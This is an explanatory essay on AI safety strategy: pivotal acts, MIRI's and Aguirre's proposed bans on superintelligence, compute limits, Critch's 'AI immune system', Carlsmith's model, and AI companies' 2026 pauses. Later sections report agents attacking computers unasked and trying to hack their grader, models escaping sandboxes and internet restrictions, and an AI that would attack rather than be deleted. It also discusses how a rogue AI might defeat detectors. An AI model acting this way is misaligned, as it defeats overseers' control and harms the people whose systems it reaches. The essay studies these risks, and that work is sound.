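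Nathan Helm-Burger agreed that a perfect technical or social solution might be enough on its own, but he expected both to be far from perfect. He foresaw a poorly organised international effort that used barely adequate AI to suppress rogue projects for a while. Max H also wanted people to pursue both solutions, so they disagreed mainly about whether one would be enough if the other failed. Max H's claim about governance is close to true by definition, since a government that can stop everyone from building AGI forever has no AGI to worry about. Real governments would have to write rules, check that people obeyed them, and keep doing so after the politicians who signed them had left office.

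### Why some supporters of pivotal acts turned to agreements

A pivotal act of the kind Yudkowsky described requires somebody to align a powerful AI in time. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions. He considered the six-month pause that others had proposed far too short. MIRI, the institute he co-founded, later drafted international agreements.

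One participant in a forum discussion described the same change of mind. This person had usually thought about peaceful pivotal acts, which involved using an aligned AGI to upload human minds that would then work out how to build an AI with good values. But the participant had come to think that alignment was too hard for humanity to count on solving, and that it would be better to stop AI development, agree internationally to ban dangerous technology, and work on enhancing human intelligence until a later generation could handle the problem.

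The participant's opponent objected to pivotal acts on moral grounds, saying that an AI that ends the danger by carrying out a few decisive tasks is a superintelligent weapon for imposing its owners' will. The opponent thought people should try hard for an agreement and consider less consensual options only if that failed. The participant asked how anyone would know it had failed while there was still time to try something else.

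Preparing a pivotal act in secret takes years and would make an agreement harder to reach. Two people may prefer agreements to pivotal acts for different reasons. Someone who gave up on pivotal acts because alignment is too hard might return to them if it became easier, but someone who objects to them on moral grounds would still object.

### Two proposals for a ban

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A protein-design program may be highly intelligent without being general, and a chatbot may have broad knowledge but act only when instructed. Aguirre would encourage such "Tool AI" but prevent the development of systems that match or exceed top human ability in all three at once.

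He would have governments require companies to report how much computing they use, and set hard caps on the amount used to train an AI and on the rate at which it can run. The caps are mainly a barrier to superintelligence. To discourage AGI, he would make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine the three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt. Developers would also have to provide extensive safety guarantees before building the most dangerous systems.

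Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence. They could then make an agreement with other countries, and national governments could enforce it, mostly through the few companies that make AI chips. If chips needed regular licences to keep working, requiring signatures from several parties would keep any single government from switching off another country's data centres.

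He sets no end date. Humanity might eventually choose to build more powerful AI, but only once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision, since it may be irreversible.

MIRI's technical governance team wrote a much more detailed proposal, with fifteen articles. It would prohibit superintelligence and stop AI development before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research. Its main limits, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists, concern the total number of calculations used in training:

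| Kind of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 calculations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 | Prohibited |

Training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 calculations, so under the draft nobody could train a new model at even a tenth of that scale. People could keep using the models they already had, and developers could build specialised systems, for example to diagnose diseases or drive cars.

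Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to move it to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, someone who hid 16 of them could break the rules by passing the monitoring threshold in about two weeks, but would need about four years to train a model large enough to reach the prohibited threshold.

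Limiting computing power would not stop people from finding better algorithms, so the draft also prohibits research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

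An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement, while a technical body tracked chips and inspected facilities. The two countries would also check on each other with their own intelligence agencies. MIRI's earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, relied more on a central international authority. The change makes the agreement easier for powerful states to accept, but if one of the two founders cheats, it might block a ruling against itself under the unanimity rule. The other would then have to act on its own evidence.

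Members could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and end these measures once the project stopped. Members could also act against countries that never signed, so the agreement would not depend entirely on consent. MIRI argues that states which see superintelligence as a threat may attack anyway, and that rules would give them alternatives.

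The United States and China both have to take part because a partial ban would give them little time. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The agreement would continue until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, established methods for aligning superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. MIRI's ban would therefore give people time, potentially decades, to find a technical solution without racing each other. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but the draft is designed for a long one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

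Members would review the agreement every three years, and any of them could leave with 12 months' notice. During that time, the others could make sure the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate with them. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. The draft acknowledges that such a state might move quickly because the chips would still exist, but it relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. Destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries much longer to respond, but it would do much more harm to everyone who uses AI.

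Some critics fear that this monitoring would help authoritarian governments. The draft accepts that governments could abuse the powers it would give them, but argues that the present course is worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That is a strong argument for preferring a ban to an unrestrained race, but it is less helpful for choosing between this ban and a milder one, such as Aguirre's proposal to collect only usage data from chips, with no access to the owners' models.

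### How quickly would a computing limit become obsolete?

Better algorithms would weaken a limit on training just as they would weaken chip inspections. Suppose a government limits training to 1/*m* of the computing needed to produce a dangerous AI, and the amount needed then falls by a factor of *r* every year. The margin lasts ln *m* / ln *r* years. The table shows how long a tenfold margin lasts with progress at full speed and with a ban that makes progress five times slower.

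| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Margin lasts at full speed | Margin lasts if progress is five times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 12.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 2.8 years |

The threefold rate is the historical trend given in *An International Agreement*. Aguirre mentions a 2.5-fold rate for image recognition and admits that a computing limit would not stay useful for very long if the most capable AI improved at that rate. The last two rows show the effect of faster progress.

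Hardware limits would have to shrink too. At the threefold rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about a fifth of one H100 after four years to provide the same protection. An ordinary home computer can have that much capacity, since most have between a tenth and a third of an H100's. *An International Agreement* says that home computers probably couldn't be monitored and that trying to would be morally undesirable, and gives this as its main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

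Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own. One such invention would use up most of a tenfold margin, and at the threefold rate the rest would last less than four months. A government might have no warning, especially if the inventor kept it secret. An entirely different kind of AI might need so little computing that the limit became irrelevant.

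A ban would slow this progress, since companies could no longer openly pay large teams to work on it or test ideas at full scale. But the fivefold slowdown in the table is only an illustration, and nobody knows how much research would continue in secret. Nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous AI either, so a limit might not start with a tenfold margin. The technical body in MIRI's proposal could change the limits as it learned more. In an emergency, its director could change them for up to thirty days without the Council's approval.

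### Could a ban last?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive for thousands of years, which is a much higher standard than MIRI's. One of their four answers is a *cultural plateau*, in which people ban AI research before the technology becomes powerful enough to destroy them. A ban could allow today's AI and forbid anything much more capable, but developers would argue about where the line was. Banning all machine learning would be clearer, and banning programming languages clearer still, but these bans would destroy much more of what people value.

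Social measures to stop AI development face three main obstacles. First, people do not agree that AI threatens their existence. In an interview quoted by Cappelen and colleagues, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the world had no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph". Second, companies and governments expect to gain a lot from better AI, and the more people depend on AI at work and at home, the harder it becomes to stop. Third, even developers who thought AI was too dangerous might continue because their rivals would.

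Cappelen and colleagues suggest several ways people might overcome these obstacles. Public debate might persuade the major governments that building more powerful AI is wrong, much as people came to reject slavery. Leaders might also ban it to protect their own position at the top. AI systems themselves might persuade people to stop, perhaps because they do not want to improve themselves. Or an accident might frighten everyone at once and give governments an obvious thing to ban, such as the ability that caused it.

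Small accidents are more likely than large ones but less likely to lead to a ban. For a ban to follow, people must also see that AI caused the accident and that no simple correction would have prevented it. If a medical AI recommended the wrong dose and killed a hundred patients, its maker could release a corrected version, and few people would demand an end to AI research. A near miss might be enough if the danger was clear. People who want a ban might also fake an accident, but if this was discovered, the public would be harder to convince next time.

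Accidents have sometimes led societies to abandon or slow a technology, which is some reason to think social measures could work. The crash of the airship Hindenburg ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made it harder to build reactors. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and governments have not banned cars or the machines that pollute. Airships also had a good substitute in aeroplanes, while a country that gave up AGI would have no equally powerful replacement and might fear that a rival was still building AGI.

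None of the successful examples has shaped technology for a thousand years. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 74% chance of lasting 30 years and a 37% chance of lasting a century, but almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. The yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 9,500 for the ban to have a 90% chance of lasting that long. A ban that gives researchers 30 years to solve alignment is therefore far more plausible than one that lets humanity do without a solution forever.

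### Where governments stood in late 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit AI development. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither includes a limit on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres.

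The American statement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese one calls them the "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two governments are discussing a ban on superintelligence in MIRI's sense. A treaty banning superintelligence would need a definition that both governments could accept.

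The American government also remained reluctant to restrain its own companies. Leading AI companies signed a White House accord in September, but it was voluntary. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the Washington summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, since they would keep competing for supremacy in AI.

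Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, to keep it always under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement might prevent some dangerous mistakes in a crisis, but both countries can keep it without slowing their development of AGI.

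MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its full agreement at once. In the first stage of its plan, the two countries promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and each begins to track AI chips and research at home. In the second stage, they set up secure channels between officials, exchange information about their most powerful systems, and notify each other before major training runs. They then negotiate limits that each can verify. The incident channel could begin the second stage, but neither country has promised to announce its training runs.

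Chips were still a source of conflict between the United States and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes export controls as one of the largest unresolved disputes between the two countries. Under MIRI's agreement, each country would have to let inspectors count and monitor its chips. China may be unwilling to allow that while the United States is trying to limit how many chips China can use. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

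## How can technical and social measures be combined?

A treaty like MIRI's depends on governments willing to sign it, while a pivotal act needs a project powerful enough to act without them. Andrew Critch, who looks for an approach between the two, agrees that humanity may need to change course decisively, but he would divide the work among many states and companies so that none has to force the change on the others.

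### Critch's AI immune system

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch calls the change itself a *pivotal outcome*. An institution that imposes it alone performs a *pivotal act*, while several institutions that each bring about part of it carry out a *pivotal process*.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of emitters also stands ready to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI, using electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. One company might design the emitters, another might build them, and each government might install them on its own territory. Critch does not claim that this would be enough to make the world safe, but he asks readers to assume so in order to discuss who could bring such a change about.

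He thinks a process is safer than an act because people can make the change in pieces instead of transforming the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier, since a company that makes one part of the change would not alarm its rivals or have to recruit people to attack them.

Building in pieces also lets people learn. If the first country's emitters destroyed a hospital's computers by mistake, other countries could change the design before installing their own. But a rogue AI could copy itself to a country with no emitters, so the first few installations would protect their owners very little. Internet security doesn't have this drawback, because a bank that fixes a flaw is safer even if nobody else does. The security half of the immune system could therefore spread without an agreement, but the emitters probably couldn't.

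Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and some countries would refuse. He asked what violence Critch had in mind for those countries, and how anyone could be sure the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would stay friendly to its citizens. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch described it in more detail.

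Another reader, who knew a lot about computer security, asked how the network would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker, an intelligence agency or a researcher testing a company's defences. The same reader thought engineers could already build machines that are practically impossible to hack, because they run only a fixed program, accept very little outside data and have several computers that check each other's results. Someone else replied that a detector of rogue AI could not be that simple, because it would have to analyse huge amounts of data from unsafe systems, and its owners would have to keep updating it, which would give an attacker a way in. A rogue AI might suppress the alarm until it had shielded its computers, or send a false signal that an emitter had fired. Both readers may be right, since the emitters could be simple and secure even if the detector that controls them is complex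 and vulnerable.

False alarms would be a problem even without an attacker. Suppose the network checks each of 100,000 data centres and factories once a day and wrongly raises the alarm in one check in a million. It would disable an innocent owner's equipment about 36 times a year. The security-minded reader suspected that non-nuclear emitters would need explosives, which would make firing one much like launching a missile. If the United States mistakenly fired an emitter at a suspected AI in Russia or China, it could start a war. The network could wait for a person to confirm each alarm, but that would give a real rogue AI more time to escape.

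A fuller design would have to specify who may inspect which computers, how much evidence justifies a shutdown, who orders it, and what happens to a country that refuses to take part. MIRI's draft agreement specifies several of these things for AI chips, and it allows attacks, as a last resort, on forbidden projects in countries that never signed. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that the immune system would look less mild if described in detail, but not his talk of a dictatorship, because MIRI's plan divides enforcement among states that also watch each other.

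A pivotal process need not involve anything as drastic as emitters. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause some of their work if they find any, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. It comes in four versions:

1. Pausing is voluntary, and developers do it because of public pressure.
2. Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
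3. One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of the developers pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they discover dangerous capabilities.

These versions are specific enough to criticise. The third, for example, gives every developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but a developer that has fallen behind could fail a test on purpose to stop the leaders. The fourth avoids this problem if the law stops only the developer whose model failed, though it works only where the law applies.

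One reader of Critch's post objected that a slow process might keep each participant from causing a disaster without making the world safer, because it could leave enough time for an outsider to cause one. Something similar happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration kept people from using tests it had not approved. This reduced the chance that a bad test would hurt somebody, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. The reader expected that the world would have only a few years once somebody could build AGI, and did not want to burden the most careful project with unnecessary steps.

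Another participant in that discussion gave planned pivotal acts only a 2–5% chance of being the solution. He complained that the concept leaves out gradual measures, such as a programme that would probably get 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If the programme persuaded a fifth of the remaining careless developers each year, about a third would still be careless after five years and about a tenth after ten. That would be an excellent result if dangerous AGI were 20 years away, but a poor one if it were three. Much of the disagreement between supporters of pivotal acts and supporters of gradual processes is therefore about how soon dangerous AGI will arrive.

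### Two accounts of what has to go right

When many actors each contribute a part, it matters how far a strong part can make up for a weak one. The *three-pillars model* divides the task into technical alignment research, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy an AGI. It assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. As a rough guide, humanity survives if the three pillars together earn 100 points. As many as 90 can come from one pillar, but each generally needs to contribute at least a few. For example, even a free and perfect alignment method is useless if the leading developers don't adopt it.

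Success on one pillar can also make another easier. Suppose researchers find a foolproof way to read an AI's intentions, which is worth 60 points for technical research. Developers could then see at once whether an AI was dangerous, so they might earn another 60 points for careful deployment with very little effort.

Carlsmith divides the task differently in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). In his model, each developer has a *capability frontier*, which is the most powerful AI it has built, and a *safety range*, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer has to keep its frontier within its safety range. *Safety progress* extends the range. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to tell where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and *capability restraint* is the ability to stop before crossing that edge.

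He compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when anyone touches them. A heat lamp can melt the slime safely, but the explorers have only a weak flashlight to find it with. Safety progress is the lamp and risk evaluation is the flashlight. Capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until they have melted the slime in front of them.

The main difference between the two accounts is that points add up, while the lamp, the flashlight and the ability to stand still depend on each other. Suppose, for example, that we could measure capability and safety on one scale, and that a developer's safety range extends 12 units beyond its frontier. The frontier advances by 10 units a year and the range by 6, so the frontier will leave the range in three years unless the developer slows down. If its tests can misjudge the distance by 5 units, it has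 to slow down after 21 months to be sure of stopping in time. If better tests reduce the error to 1 unit, it can continue at full speed for 33 months. The better tests don't make any AI safer, but they reduce the restraint the developer needs by a year. If competition prevents it from slowing down at all, the tests don't help, however accurate they are.

Carlsmith also distinguishes how hard the technical problem is, which people can't change, from how competently they respond, which they can. He warns against preparing only for the worst case. For example, people who plan mainly for a discovery that turns every old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence may end up supporting a very coercive world government. But he is also disturbed by how many plans would end in people dying if the problem turns out to be hard. If people can't both control superintelligent AI and get its main benefits,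 he would accept giving up some of those benefits.

The same disaster can have both a technical and a social explanation. Suppose two companies are close to building AGI. The first has an alignment method that probably works, and its careful managers want another six months of testing. Then they hear a false rumour that the second company is about to release an AGI with hardly any testing, so they release their own system immediately. That system has a hidden fault, and nobody can stop it.

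In the three-pillars model, the companies might have earned 45 points for technical research, 35 for careful deployment and only 5 for coordination, leaving them 15 points short. They could improve coordination by agreeing that neither will release an AGI before finishing its tests. In Carlsmith's account, the managers lacked restraint partly because they had misjudged the risk from their competitor. A less demanding remedy might then be an inspector whom both companies trusted, who could have told the managers that the rumour was false.

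Carlsmith's account is more useful here because it treats information separately. But if the rumour had been true, an inspector would only have confirmed the managers' fears, and they would have needed an agreement or a government that could stop the competitor. Carlsmith groups such agreements with a single company's private caution, under capability restraint. The three-pillars model separates the two, which makes it easier to see that two careful companies can still push each other into a disaster.

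### Using AI to improve all three factors

The managers might have avoided the choice if their AI could have finished six months of tests in one month. Carlsmith wants people to try extremely hard to use AI labour for safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. An AI too weak to be very dangerous might do alignment research, design better tests, or help two governments negotiate and monitor a pause. A specialised scientific AI might instead help upload human researchers. As Carlsmith understands their plan, MIRI's leaders would first get a worldwide pause and then use enhanced human researchers.

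But companies can use the same AI to build more powerful systems. In the example above, the frontier crosses the edge of the safety range in three years. If AI labour doubles the speed of both capability research and safety research, the frontier advances by 20 units a year and the range by 12, so the frontier crosses the edge after 18 months. To keep the original three years, safety research would have to become about 2.7 times as fast while capability research became twice as fast. Companies would therefore have to deliberately assign AI labour to safety rather than speed up both kinds of research equally.

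Carlsmith is also unsure how much AI could contribute to a global pause. AI could make monitoring easier, but the main obstacle may be a lack of political will, which more AI labour might not change.

### Could safe AIs defend people against unsafe ones?

Even if most developers show restraint, one may still release an unsafe AI, and everyone else's AIs might then have to defend against it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes defence part of his case for building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he expects AI to be among people's best tools against other AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously.

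*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) examines whether intent-aligned AIs could stop an AI capable of taking over the world. It considers two kinds of attack. In one, a released AI gradually becomes part of important systems, then strikes everywhere at once. In the other, an AI escapes before its release and quickly exploits existing weaknesses. The paper proposes separate defences for computer networks, biological threats and physical infrastructure, along with safety measures and policies for AI itself.

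The first AIs to attack may be weak. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that an AI which expects its developer to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. An AI may also overestimate its strength or have a goal that doesn't require taking over the world. Defenders could learn a lot from such failures if the early attacks were obvious enough to notice and weak enough to survive.

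An attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 showed what an early failure might look like. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) noted that the economic damage was minimal but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That is one executive's guess, and his company competes with OpenAI. Even if he is wrong by several years, defenders would have little time to secure the world's computers.

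Attack can be easier than defence, partly because an attacker needs only one way in. If defenders have a 90% chance each of protecting computer networks, stopping an engineered disease and protecting power stations, their chance of succeeding at all three is about 73%. Safe AIs would also presumably obey the law, whereas an unsafe one could steal computers, money and weapons.

A defender may also have to control much more than it protects. In *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, Thiessen imagines an AI that guards his home. An enemy could cut off its electricity or destroy its processor with a laser from far away, so the guard would have to watch and control a large part of the outside world. If millions of people had such guards, the guards would also have to watch each other, and every owner would have to trust the others' AIs.

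Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on the weapon. If a safe AI finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's makers can send a fix to a billion computers almost for free, though many owners will be slow to install it. A vaccine is much harder to distribute, because somebody has to manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them, while an attacker may need to release a virus only once. A strong defence against hacking would therefore not be enough if the same AI could design a plague.

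Successful defense also depends on how many resources safe AIs have relative to unsafe ones. Suppose stopping an attack takes 20 times the resources needed to launch it. The defenders can keep up as long as safe AIs have more than 20 times the resources of unsafe ones. If unsafe AIs start with 1% of all resources, the defenders have 99 times as much and can win comfortably. But an efficiency gap could gradually remove this advantage. If safe resources grow continuously at 5% a year and unsafe ones at 10%, the defenders fall below the 20-to-1 ratio after about 32 years. If unsafe resources grow at 50% a year, this takes about three and a half years.

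Defence by many safe AIs works best when defenders can act quickly and with few resources in every field that matters, and when unsafe AIs remain rare. Technical research can reduce the resources defence requires and make safe AI more efficient. Social measures are still needed to get owners to install the protections, give defenders the right to act on other people's property, and limit the resources that unsafe AIs can acquire.

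### What did AI companies give up in 2026?

Both the three-pillars model and Carlsmith's account require developers to accept some delay. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and the company had promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. It revised the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes commercial sense, because a company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose its lead without making the world much safer. But leads on Epoch's index had typically lasted about seven weeks, so Anthropic might seldom be far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

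Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that by June, Anthropic planned to spend the next few months asking governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Sceptics suspected a business strategy. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing, thought the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

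In July more than 1,300 employees, some from every leading American AI company, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that the signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter on their official accounts. The letter showed that support for slowing down was common inside the companies, but the signatories asked for tools to slow development later, and the letter did not commit any company to a delay.

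OpenAI was the first of the two to give up a noticeable amount of training time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

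Early in September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that an agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. That shortage makes it harder to judge how much a safety pause would cost, since computers that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers instead.

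In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published soon afterwards, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its promises and would inspect its training process as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

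Altman matched the commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public instead. Holding back a product would reduce misuse by customers, but it would do nothing about an AI that escaped during training, and the company could still use the withheld AI to build the next one.

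By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. They could correct a false rumour like the one that caused the disaster in the earlier example, provided their employers let them share what they learned. A company that lets them in gives up some privacy and staff time, but it doesn't have to stop its work. That may be why a rival matched this step so quickly.

Amodei also explains why companies copy each other by what he calls a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is plausible for evaluators and published research, since a good reputation may be worth more than they cost. It is less plausible for a long pause, because a company that paused might lose its lead.

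Amodei admits that companies can't take the other two steps alone. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, some agreements between competitors raise legal problems and would need government support, and neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed Amodei's call to slow down. Since laws take time, he wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supported restricting China's access to advanced chips and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Americans will accept that condition more easily than the Chinese will.

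He also answered an old objection to pauses, that researchers would have nothing useful to do with the extra time. He agreed that this was true in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thought the models of 2026 were good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The pauses whose length the companies disclosed lasted only weeks.

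OpenAI paused again later in September, after more security failures. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and that agents had accessed government websites without permission. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). At the end of November, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

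On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This was a real sacrifice because OpenAI's rivals were close behind. But the company released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so its customers waited only weeks for a newer model.

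Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, postponing the initial training of its next leading models by six weeks. It said no safety incident had prompted the decision. In Carlsmith's terms, this is restraint before anyone has seen the frontier leave the safety range, whereas OpenAI stopped after its models had escaped their limits. Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical lead on Epoch's index, so Anthropic could lose its position if rivals don't slow down too.

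Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the wait could become longer over time. The wait would slow progress more the faster AI improves itself. If each model took seven weeks to build the next, the wait would extend each generation to nine weeks and slow progress by about 22%. If a generation took only one week, the same wait would slow progress by two-thirds. However fast the AI worked, there could be at most 26 generations a year. The real slowdown would be smaller, because older models could keep doing research during the wait.

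As AI research sped up, a rival that didn't wait would gain more from its faster progress, so the rule would become hardest to keep when it mattered most. Amodei therefore wants to put speed limits into law, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and controls on the overall pace of AI. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely.

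Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as people became more confident in those safeguards.

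OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It decided to publish its own progress on this measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from tests on its private code. A rival could pass a threshold without anyone outside being able to prove it. Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, proposed no way to enforce the limits.
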